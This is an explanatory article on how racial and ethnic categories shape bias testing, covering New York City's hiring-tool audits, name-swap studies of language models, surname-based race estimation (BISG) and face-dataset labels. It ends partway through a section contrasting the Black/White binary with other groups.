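New York City makes employers publish bias audits of some automated hiring tools, using seven racial and ethnic categories from a federal workforce report. The categories don't include one for Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) applicants, and auditors may omit results for very small groups, often Indigenous people and Pacific Islanders. Researchers who test language models write the applications themselves, so they can choose their groups more freely. Most still use White and Black names, often with Hispanic and Asian ones. A study from November 2026 added Arab and Native American applicants, but the models often failed to identify the Native American ones.

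### The categories behind New York's audits

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, has required companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 to file the federal workforce report, EEO-1, every year since 1966 (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Employers count the men and women in ten job categories and sort them into seven groups: Hispanic, White, Black, Asian, Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and two or more races. They count Middle Eastern and North African (MENA) workers as White.

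New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, uses these categories. Employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and divides it by the highest rate of any group to get the impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the median. Auditors report results by sex, by race and by combinations of the two.

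The law sets no minimum ratio, but people often apply the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose a tool screens 10,000 applicants.

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 1,700 | 816 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Two or more races | 300 | 141 | 47% | 0.94 |
| Black | 2,000 | 900 | 45% | 0.90 |
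| Hispanic | 1,800 | 792 | 44% | 0.88 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 120 | 42 | 35% | 0.70 (optional) |
| Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | 80 | 28 | 35% | 0.70 (optional) |

Auditors may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which here means fewer than 200 people. The only two ratios below 0.8 are for groups this small, so auditors may omit both.

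The rule is based on a group's share of the applicants, although the precision of a group's rate depends on the number of people in it. If 100,000 people applied in the same proportions, the 1,200 American Indian applicants would be enough to estimate their rate to within about 3 percentage points, but the auditor could still omit their ratio. Auditors can also omit more groups when they combine race with sex. People of two or more races are 3 per cent of the applicants above, but if half are women, the women and the men are each 1.5 per cent, which is below the threshold.

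Now suppose that 150 of the 4,000 White applicants are MENA and that the tool selects 45 of them, or 30 per cent. The other White applicants have a rate of 50.8 per cent, so the MENA impact ratio would be 0.59, but the audit shows only the combined White rate of 50 per cent. A separate MENA category might not reveal the problem, because the group makes up 1.5 per cent of all applicants and the rule lets auditors omit groups below 2 per cent. The MENA share of the US population is also below 2 per cent, so many auditors could omit the group even if the city added the category.

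### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Nearly all covered only the groups the law requires, and auditors often gave no impact ratio for Pacific Islander or American Indian applicants because of the 2 per cent rule. An earlier analysis they cite found that 20 per cent of 386 impact ratios were missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups.

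In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool had selected a non-White group at less than four-fifths of the White rate. In the rest, both the group with the lowest rate and the benchmark group varied. A test that compared each group only with White applicants could have missed many of those gaps.

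Auditors also disagreed about which groups could be the benchmark, meaning the group with the highest selection rate. This was generally why 54 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition. If the 80 Pacific Islanders in the example had a selection rate of 60 per cent and the auditor still used the White rate as the benchmark, their ratio would be 1.2.

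A bigger problem is that many applicants don't state their race or sex. This information was missing for some applicants in 83 per cent of the audits, and in several audits it was missing for far more people than had given it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, the tool selected s of them, and x applicants have no recorded race, the group's true selection rate lies between

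s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit is the group's rate if all x people belong to it and the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit is its rate if the tool selected them all instead. If 500 more people had applied in the example without stating their race, the White rate could be anywhere from 44 to 56 per cent, and the American Indian rate anywhere from 7 to 87 per cent.

By this method, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could in fact be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same racial mix as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

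Some audits provide little information about any group. About one in six audit reports relied on test data instead of records of real use, and some auditors had filled these datasets with randomly generated scores. The law also lets auditors pool records from several employers. Pooling can raise the number of people in small groups, but readers often can't tell whether the data include an employer's own applicants. The team found published audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools.

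### The federal retreat

On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1 report, through which it collects demographic data from employers. The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that requiring the report may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify their workforce (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The proposal also describes the data as unnecessary for enforcement and too burdensome to collect. Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights organisations replied that the agency would lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination. The proposal still had to go through a 30-day comment period and final approval before the requirement could end.

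New York's Local Law 144 audits must cover the categories that employers are "required" to report to the EEOC. If the EEOC ends the report, city officials might have to write their own list, and they could add a MENA category to it.

The federal government had already cut back its enforcement against disparate impact, the type of discrimination that impact ratios help detect. Disparate impact occurs when a practice puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone can prove intent. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and that September the EEOC moved to close its pending ones. Workers can still sue employers themselves, because Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991.

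### From human employers to language models

An audit of real applicants can reveal a gap between groups but not its cause, since the groups may differ in qualifications. In a name-swap test, researchers avoid this problem by changing only the name or other identity cues on an application and comparing the responses. In the best-known example, a 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with names such as Emily or Greg received about 50 per cent more calls than those with equal qualifications and names such as Lakisha or Jamal.

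Researchers now test language models for bias too, and some still use only Black and White groups. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models on 76 occupations, using names from a large 2022 experiment on human employers. Those names cover only Black and White men and women. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) asked small models to choose between first names in everyday sentences. It measured race only by how strongly people associate a name with White Americans, so a Korean name and a Nigerian name can receive the same value.

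Other studies cover more groups. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) separated South Asian names from other Asian names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used six groups, with Arab applicants representing the MENA category.

| Hiring test | Groups | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Bone and colleagues | Black, White | Ten open models from 2025 or later |
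| Vohra and Ravikiran | Asian, Black, Hispanic, White | Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Roy and colleagues | Asian, Black, Hispanic, South Asian, White | Four open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Keita and colleagues | Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American, White | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B |

None of these tests includes Pacific Islanders.

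### Six groups on the same résumé

Keita and colleagues began with 2,484 anonymised résumés from 24 occupational fields. They made twelve versions of each, for men and women in six groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns, a few descriptive words that varied with gender, and a closing passage about the applicant's background. For example, this passage mentioned the National Society of Black Engineers for Black applicants, speaking Arabic for Arab applicants, and tribal college programmes for Native American applicants.

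Five models processed all 29,808 versions in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert with fairness training. In each role, they estimated a salary under three different instructions, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation, for a total of about 1.49 million requests. The models date from 2023 or 2024, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-3.5, so the results may not apply to the models employers use now.

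The table shows how much higher the models' estimates were for each group than for White applicants of the same gender when the models acted as the ordinary recruiter and were told to consider the entire profile. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab men | +$947 | +$560 | – | – | – |
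| Arab women | +$945 | +$610 | – | – | – |
| Asian men | +$922 | +$563 | +$1,305 | – | +$2,329 |
| Asian women | +$828 | +$800 | +$1,285 | – | – |
| Black men | – | – | +$1,271 | – | +$1,800 |
| Black women | +$508 | – | +$843 | – | – |
| Hispanic men | – | – | +$852 | – | – |
| Hispanic women | – | – | +$633 | – | – |
| Native American men and women | – | – | – | – | – |
| Significant differences between any two groups, out of 30 | 19 | 17 | 16 | 0 | 5 |

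Every significant difference from the White versions favoured the other group, though most were below 2 per cent of the estimated salary. GPT-4o-mini gave both Arab and Asian applicants higher estimates than White ones, but a test limited to Black and White applicants would have found no significant racial difference in that model. The gender gap was more consistent, with all five models estimating higher salaries for men in both roles, by 1 to 3 per cent on average.

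In the senior role, GPT-3.5 showed 14 significant racial differences, GPT-4o-mini 17, DeepSeek 21, Llama 17 and Mistral 8. Most differences between White applicants and another group again favoured the other group, but Mistral estimated $1,270 less for Arab men than for White men.

The Llama figure is misleading because 16 of Llama's 17 significant differences come from a gap that Keita and colleagues attribute to how they produced the data. In that role, Llama's estimates for White and Native American applicants were about $18,000 to $22,000 lower than for the other four groups, but the full-profile answers for those two groups were generated in a separate run. If the gap were real, it would be by far the largest racial gap in the study.

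The smaller differences are hard to attribute to race, because the background passages also contain information that an employer might value. Speaking Arabic is a skill, and membership of an engineering society could suggest professional standing. Language skills can't be the whole explanation, because the Hispanic applicants also spoke a second language but gained an advantage over White applicants only with DeepSeek. The written recommendations showed no consistent racial pattern either. For the senior role, the frequency of words for warmth or assertiveness differed significantly in 48 of 130 comparisons. Of these differences, 27 matched common stereotypes and 21 went in the opposite direction.

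### Did the models recognise the groups?

Keita and colleagues then asked four of the models, all except GPT-3.5, to identify the race or ethnicity of 504 applicants, with "cannot tell" as an option. They tested each model twice on each applicant, once with the full application and once with only a title and name.

| Intended group | Identified from the full application | Identified from title and name |
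|---|---|---|
| Arab | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| Asian | 99.1% | 81.2% |
| Black | 98.5% | 45.8% |
| Hispanic | 99.7% | 83.9% |
| Native American | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| White | 7.7% | 30.4% |

When the models didn't identify Native American or White applicants from the full application, they mostly answered "cannot tell". These two groups also had the lowest average salary estimates. The models may therefore have favoured applicants who clearly belonged to a minority over applicants whose group was unclear, which is different from favouring particular races over White people.

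This weakens the Native American result most. No model in either role gave significantly different salaries to Native American and White applicants. That could mean the models treated the two groups equally, or often didn't detect either group.

The check has its own weakness, because it records only a model's stated answer. The Native American applications contained strong clues, mentioning reservation projects and a tribal organisation or a Native science and engineering society. An answer of "cannot tell" may be a refusal to guess someone's race, and the clues could still influence the model's salary estimate.

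### Why the studies disagree

Other studies have found bias both for and against Black candidates. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found that models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates when prompts included realistic details. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent this. Jiafu An and co-workers (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones.

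Newer models show smaller racial gaps or none in some tests. None of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Roy and colleagues tested four models with 400 first names on résumés for jobs in India. They found no significant differences in three of the models and 29 in the fourth, Nemotron-3-Ultra. Nemotron gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Age mattered most in the test by Bone and colleagues. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made models 3.6 per cent less likely to call back older applicants.

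The studies disagree partly because they measure different outputs. Karvonen and Marks measured interview decisions, while Keita and colleagues measured salaries, and a model could favour women for interviews and still suggest lower pay for them. An earlier study of hiring emails found that acceptance rates varied across 820 versions of the prompt. Models also change, and Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2026 study in which the direction of bias reversed between older and newer ones.

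The format of the test can also hide a preference. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under names from four racial groups and allowed ties, the models ranked them equal every time. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties were not evidence of racial fairness. To get a usable result, the researchers had to give the candidates different qualifications and rotate the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality.

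A bias test can show a gap that doesn't exist if it doesn't balance Black and White names across the same applications. In one side experiment, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale after a change of wording, because Black and White names were on different applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

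### What a name can and cannot signal

A name-swap test measures how a model responds to the race that a name suggests, so it works only if the model recognizes that race. In the recognition check, the models identified fewer than half of the Black applicants as Black from a title and name alone, although Black names are standard in these tests. A null result from a names-only test may therefore mean that the model did not infer race from the names. Vohra and Ravikiran list this possibility among the limits of their study because they did not measure recognition.

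Names also carry information about education, income and citizenship. If a model gives a lower score to one Black-sounding name, the cause may be the social class people associate with that name. Researchers can reduce this problem by using many names for each group. Vohra and Ravikiran used five names for each combination of race and gender, while Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names for each.

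Some identities have no distinctive names. About half of the Native American applicants in the six-group test had a first name, such as Michael, that was also on the White list, and no name can show whether someone is a citizen of a tribe. Multiracial people are equally hard to represent with names.

Adding a group's organisations and languages to a résumé makes the applicant's identity clearer, but the résumés then differ in more than identity. Real applicants also reveal their background through their writing. Valentin Hofmann and co-workers found in 2024 that language models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. A test that changes only the name on a résumé would not detect this bias.

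## What happens when race is guessed instead of asked?

Companies that don't know their customers' race often estimate it from surnames and addresses. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), depends on census tables. It works best for White people and worse for Hispanic, Black and Asian people, and it has no category for people of Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) descent. It can also make the gap an evaluator is measuring look smaller or larger than it is. Makers of image datasets guess race from faces instead, and they differ on who belongs under the same racial labels.

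### Why companies guess

Federal rules require most mortgage lenders to record applicants' race, but generally forbid lenders to ask about it for other consumer credit, such as car loans and credit cards. A regulator checking those loans for discrimination has to estimate race, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a BISG method for doing so in 2014. Developers also leave race out by choice. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, attributes this to the colour-blind tendency of US discrimination law.

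Health insurers and hospitals may ask patients about race, but *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) reports that their records are often incomplete or unreliable. Some records come from forms with too few options, and others from a third party's judgement. Online platforms usually have a name and a rough location. Meta uses BISG in a system meant to even out which racial groups see certain ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that the company assigns a person to the most likely group if that group's probability reaches 50 per cent.

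### How BISG works

The research organisation RAND developed BISG in 2009. The formula is

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The first term on the right is the share of people with a given surname who belong to a given race. The second is the share of all people of that race who live in a particular place, such as a census block. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the user multiplies the two terms for each race and then scales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

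If a country has 20 million Asian and 190 million White people, a neighbourhood with 1,000 Asian and 3,800 White residents contains 5 of every 100,000 Asian people and 2 of every 100,000 White people. For a surname held by equal numbers of Asian and White people, each figure is multiplied by 0.5, the group's share of the surname. This gives 2.5 for Asian and 1 for White, so a resident with the surname has a 71 per cent chance of being Asian (2.5 out of 3.5). In a neighbourhood with 200 Asian and 3,800 White residents, the products are 0.5 and 1, and the chance falls to 33 per cent.

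*Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) describes the 2010 census table used for the surname part of the estimate. The table lists 162,254 surnames, which cover about 90 per cent of the population. For everyone else, the estimate is based only on where they live. The method uses six categories: American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, Hispanic, White, and multiracial. A company that relies on it therefore cannot separate Pacific Islanders from Asian people.

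BISG also assumes, often wrongly, that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. The formula treats Asian Americans named Patel and Kim as equally likely to live in a Koreatown. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) tries to reduce this error by using voter lists to find which surnames are common in which places.

### How often is the guess right?

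Six Southern states record the race that voters report when they register, so researchers can check the estimates there. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) checked estimates for more than 38 million voters, using a version of BISG that also uses first names. The table shows how often the most likely race matched the voter's own answer.

| Group | Women | Men |
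|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |

The Asian figures may be better in California or Hawaii, where more Asian people live and an address gives stronger evidence.

Many Black and White Americans share surnames, so BISG identifies Black people largely by where they live, and does so more easily in mostly Black neighbourhoods than in mostly White ones. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes a rival method, cites a Florida study by Lisa Argyle and Michael Barber in which BISG had an overall error rate of 15.1 per cent. Argyle and Barber found that BISG was most likely to mislabel minority voters as White in wealthy, highly educated areas. The people it correctly labels Black may therefore be poorer, on average, than Black people as a whole.

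Figures for Indigenous and multiracial people are scarce. Dasanaike puts everyone outside the four groups above into "another category", so the study gives no separate result for either. The way the formula works suggests that it classifies both groups poorly. A Native person named Johnson who lives in Phoenix, for example, will probably be classified as White or Black. The evidence is stronger for Native people who live on a reservation or have one of the few surnames, such as Begay among the Navajo, that belong almost entirely to Native people.

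Multiracial people have almost no distinctive surnames. If 5 per cent of people with a surname are multiracial, and multiracial people are twice as likely as anyone else to live in a certain neighbourhood, the formula gives a resident with that name a 9.5 per cent chance of being multiracial. A rule that picks the most likely race, or requires a 50 per cent probability, always puts that person in another group.

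### Why the method cannot return a MENA result

BISG assigns each person a probability for each category in the census tables. The surname table has no MENA column, so it does not show what share of people named Khoury are MENA. A Lebanese American with that name will usually be classified as White, as in the federal data. A software developer cannot solve this by adding a seventh category, because no official figures exist for it. The Census Bureau would first have to collect MENA as a category and publish surname and neighbourhood tables that include it.

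In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) describe a possible way around this. They replace the surname table with a list of names typical of a group, which a language model can write. The list alone is a poor guide, since theirs for Asian people included Lee, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. The method therefore compares the places where names like those on the list are common with the places where the group lives, and uses the match to estimate how strongly a name signals membership.

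The method was about as accurate as BISG wherever both could run. The tests covered voters in Florida and North Carolina, Chinese and Japanese people in the 1900 census, and religious sects in Lebanon, but not MENA Americans. To try it on MENA Americans, a researcher would need either good data on where they live or a very good list, plus some people's own answers to check the results against.

### How a guess changes the measured gap

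Suppose 2,000 people apply for a loan, and each has one of two surnames. Of the 1,000 people with the first surname, 900 are Black and 100 are White. Of the 1,000 with the second, 100 are Black and 900 are White. The lender approves 60 per cent of Black applicants and 80 per cent of White applicants, whatever their surname. An evaluator who doesn't know anyone's race sees only approval rates of 62 per cent for the first surname and 78 per cent for the second.

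| Method | Black approval rate | White approval rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking people | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Cut-off | 62% | 78% | 16 points |
| Weighting by probability | 63.6% | 76.4% | 12.8 points |
| BIRDiE | 60% | 80% | 20 points |

With a cut-off, the evaluator labels everyone with the first surname Black and everyone with the second White. Each group then contains some people from the other, which pulls the two rates together. For two groups, Chasalow and colleagues show that

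measured gap = true gap × (1 − e₁ − e₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are the shares of people with each label who belong to the other group. Here both are 10 per cent, so the measured gap is 80 per cent of the true one. A cut-off also distort the size of groups. When Chasalow and colleagues gave each Florida voter the most likely race, they overestimated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and underestimated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities reduced the errors to 1.4 and 0.8 points, both underestimates.

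Weighting applicants by their racial probabilities gives better headcounts but not necessarily better estimates of the gap in approval rates. Each applicant with the first surname counts as 0.9 of a Black applicant and 0.1 of a White applicant. The estimated gap would be correct if approval depended only on surname and place, but in the example it depends on race. Weighting treats the 900 Black and 100 White applicants with the first surname as if they all had the same chance of a loan.

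Guessing race hides far more of the gap in error rates when a group is small. Suppose a file of 10,000 people includes 100 Indigenous people, and BISG gives them an average probability of 20 per cent of being Indigenous and everyone else 0.8 per cent. The probabilities add up to about 99, so the headcount looks right, but about 80 per cent of the "Indigenous" weight belongs to people who are not Indigenous. If a model wrongly turns down 40 per cent of Indigenous applicants and 10 per cent of others, the weighted rates are about 16 and 10 per cent, so a 30-point gap appears as a 6-point gap.

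Evidence from real loans is mixed on whether BISG understates or exaggerates racial gaps. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites research on small-business loans in which weighting by BISG gave an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points when researchers estimated race from photographs. Estimates from photographs can also be wrong, so the comparison shows that the choice of method matters but does not clearly show which figure is right. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites two mortgage studies in which BISG exaggerated racial gaps. Differences between places can explain this. BISG gives White residents of a mostly Black neighbourhood a higher probability of being Black, so if lenders charge everyone there more, the formula attributes part of the effect of the place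 to race.

### A correction, and where it fails

BIRDiE, which Cory McCartan and co-workers published in 2025, corrects for the mixing of groups. It assumes that people of the same race in the same place have the same average outcome whatever their surname. In the loan example, this gives two equations for the Black rate B and the White rate W:

0.9B + 0.1W = 62 and 0.1B + 0.9W = 78

The only solution is B = 60 and W = 80, the true rates. The full method does this for many surnames and places at once, and can account for other characteristics.

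BIRDiE's assumption that surname does not directly affect the outcome is doubtful for an AI system that reads names. If a hiring model gives lower scores to everyone named Washington, including White applicants, BIRDiE can misstate the racial gap. The assumption is easier to defend for a system that never receives the name.

Dasanaike also found that a woman who takes the surname of a husband of another race is often misclassified as his race, a problem that mainly affects Asian and Hispanic women. Such women make up 13.1 per cent of Asian women and 5.8 per cent of Hispanic women in the six states. Leaving them out reduces the accuracy gap between Asian women and men from 9.6 to 4.9 points, so married surnames explain about half of it.

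Old voter files in North Carolina show some women's earlier surnames. Among women who lived with a man of another race and shared his surname, using the earlier name raised the share classified correctly from 10.9 to 50.6 per cent for Hispanic women and from 13.5 to 40.1 per cent for Asian women. These women also differ politically from other women of their race, which violates BIRDiE's assumption, so the method nearly doubled the estimated gender gap in party support among Asian voters. Dasanaike recommends using a maiden name where the records include one, or ignoring the married surname. The study concerns voting, but a lender comparing Asian women with Asian men would face the same risk if women who marry outside the group differ in income or credit history.

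When no assumption seems safe, an evaluator can report a range. Suppose 1,000 patients need treatment, and a model misses 200 of them. BISG's estimated probabilities of being Hispanic add up to 40 among the missed patients and 120 among the others, which gives a Hispanic false negative rate of 25 per cent (40 out of 160). If the probabilities for the missed patients are on average 5 percentage points too low, 50 of them are Hispanic and the rate is 29 per cent. If they are 5 points too high, the rate is 20 per cent, the same as for all patients. Wastvedt and colleagues propose repeating this calculation for every plausible combination of errors and publishing the highest and lowest results. The range is only as reliable as the evaluator's judgement of which errors are plausible, and for small groups it may be too wide to use.

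### Do image datasets agree about race?

Tests of face-analysis software need photographs with racial labels, and annotators usually assign these by looking at the face. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) examined four datasets that researchers use to test for bias: FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW. All four have categories for Black, White, East Asian and South Asian people. Khan and Fu trained one classifier on each dataset to assign race the way that dataset does, then used all four to label the same faces.

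They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if the classifiers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. Averaged over the datasets, kappa was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. The classifier trained on BFW matched 90 per cent of BFW's own labels, but only 72 per cent of the labels in the other three datasets.

The datasets contain different photographs, which could have caused some of this disagreement. To check, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. For every dataset except LAOFIW, these three classifiers agreed with one another more than the original four did, although each was trained on far fewer faces. This suggests that the datasets' race labels follow different rules. The classifiers also tended to disagree about the same people across different photographs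 of them.

Khan and Fu then collected photographs of eight ethnic groups, two from each region that the labels are supposed to cover.

| Ethnic group | Photographs | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

They conclude that the labels partly encode stereotypes. On this view, the classifiers agree about Black faces because the datasets contain a narrow range of Black people, most of whom look West African, and disagree about Ethiopians because the datasets include few of them. The samples are too small to rank the groups exactly, but the differences between Koreans and Filipinos, and between Gambians and Ethiopians, are large. A face-analysis system could therefore pass a test on "Asian" faces even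 if many Filipinos look like few of the people in it.

Khan and Fu point out that none of the four labels covers Indigenous peoples of the Americas, and that it is unclear where people from the Middle East or North Africa belong. The scheme also has no Hispanic or multiracial category.

### What a skin-tone scale can and cannot show

Annotators can instead rate skin tone, which doesn't require them to decide anyone's race. *Gender Shades* (2018) made this approach well known. In it, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed whether a face was male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They rated each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists designed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, and combined its six types into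 "lighter" and "darker".

The software made errors on up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The overall accuracy figures did not show this difference, and neither would results broken down only by sex or only by skin tone.

Choosing African and Nordic parliaments gave clear groups at both ends of the scale but left out most people in between. The lighter/darker comparison resembles the Black/White one in this respect. Later scales have more steps, such as the ten-shade scale that the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022.

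More shades do not solve the main problem, which is that people with the same skin tone can belong to different groups and have different facial features. A Korean, a Lebanese, a Mexican and a Navajo person may all receive the same rating. If software makes errors on 14 per cent of the Navajo faces at that shade and 2 per cent of the others, and each group supplies a quarter of the photographs, the error rate for the shade is 5 per cent. In NIST's face recognition tests, many algorithms confused East Asian faces far more often than Eastern European ones, although many people in both groups have light skin.

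Hispanic people's skin tones cover the whole scale, so a skin tone rating can't identify them as a group. But it can show whether software works worse for darker-skinned Hispanic people than for lighter-skinned ones, which the Hispanic label alone can't. The two measures are most useful together, though skin tone is the better one when the suspected cause of an error is physical, such as a camera that exposes dark skin badly.

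### If the 2030 census did not ask about race

The Census Bureau's proposal would remove the race question from the 2030 census form but keep it in the American Community Survey. It leaves open whether government records would replace people's answers. Contreras reports that the Bureau already combines such records to determine people's race in administrative data.

The consequences for BISG can only be inferred. Companies could continue to use the 2020 tables, but the estimates would gradually get worse. The surname data would probably go out of date slowly, since the racial mix of people named Garcia changes little in ten years. Neighbourhoods can change much faster. In the earlier example, if the Asian population of a neighbourhood grew from 200 to 1,000 after 2020, a company using the old figures would estimate a 33 per cent chance that a resident with the shared surname was Asian, when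 the correct figure was 71 per cent.

The American Community Survey could supply newer neighbourhood figures, but they would cover larger areas and have wider margins of error. It would be a poor source for a surname table. A survey that reached one person in ten would include only about ten people with a rare surname shared by 100. If half of those ten were Asian, the margin of error would be about 31 percentage points either way. Statisticians would also lose the new census race totals they need to correct the American Community Survey's sample.

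Researchers could also build surname tables from the six Southern states' voter files. Those tables would describe registered voters in the South and would be least reliable for groups that mostly live elsewhere, such as Pacific Islanders and many tribes. If the Bureau instead filled in race from records, the accuracy of BISG would depend on those records. If some of the race labels were themselves estimates, BISG would repeat their errors, and a company that checked its results against the new census figures would not notice.

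A 2030 census that used the 2024 standards could give the Census Bureau the data to publish its first surname table with a Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) column. If that census left out the race and ethnicity question, the next chance to collect that data from the whole population would be in 2040.

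## Is there a good case for putting the Black/White comparison first?

There is a good case for reporting the gap between Black and White people in nearly every US test for racial bias, but not for treating that gap as a measure of racial fairness as a whole. The long dispute over the Black/White binary often treats three claims as one: that this gap matters most, that researchers should always report it, and that it can represent every other group. Defenders of the binary have strong arguments for always reporting the gap and reasonable arguments that it matters most, but their best argument that it matters most undermines the claim that it can represent every other group.

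### Cases that a Black/White history omits

Perea objects that books on race and constitutional law leave out Latinos' legal struggles, and that this omission helps negative stereotypes of Latinos persist. Mexican Americans had challenged segregated schools and all-White juries before *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation.

In one of those cases, *Hernandez v. Texas*, the state made the same mistake as a fairness test that counts Hispanic people as White. Alcoff recounts in *Visible Identities* that an all-White jury had convicted a Mexican American man of murder in a county where, according to one of his lawyers, no Hispanic person had served on a jury in living memory. The Texas court found no discrimination because it classed Mexicans as White, like the jurors. Yet a sign in the same courthouse directed Mexican men to the toilet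 for "colored men". The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction two weeks before *Brown*, without deciding that Mexican Americans were a race.

A century earlier, California's Supreme Court had merged groups instead. In 1854 it freed George Hall, a White man convicted of murder on a Chinese witness's testimony. State law barred Black people and Indians from testifying against White people. The court held that the Chinese were Indians, because Native Americans' ancestors might have come from Asia, and added that "black" meant everyone who was not White. Alcoff points out that the same logic could have made "white" mean everyone who was not Black, and argues that the courts used whichever classification let them discriminate. Fairness researchers face the same choice between White/non-White and Black/non-Black codings.

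Chinese immigrants also won a ruling that matters well beyond their own group. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), a case about San Francisco's treatment of Chinese laundrymen, the Supreme Court held that officials violate the Constitution when they apply a racially neutral law in a discriminatory way. Bunk's *A New Theory of Race in America* describes the case in an interview with the political scientist Claire Jean Kim, who says few people other than students of constitutional law know it.

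### Why one scale cannot place every group

Alcoff also argues that the binary treats race as a matter of skin colour and places every other group somewhere between Black and White. On Alcoff's account, racism also targets people for other physical features, for their cultural origin, and for seeming foreign, however long their families have lived in the country. Insults aimed at Latinos and Asian Americans often refer to language, migration or the shape of the eyes, not colour.

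Kim had made a similar point in 1999 with the theory of racial triangulation. Kim (2004), in *Asian Americans are People of Color, Too … Aren't They?*, summarises the theory using two axes, superior/inferior and insider/foreigner. White Americans placed Asian Americans between themselves and Black people on the first axis, and as more foreign than both on the second.

Suppose a bank uses one model to approve loans and another to flag applications that may be fraudulent.

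| Group | Creditworthy applicants turned down | Honest applicants flagged for fraud |
|---|---|---|
| White | 10% | 4% |
| Black | 20% | 5% |
| Asian | 13% | 16% |

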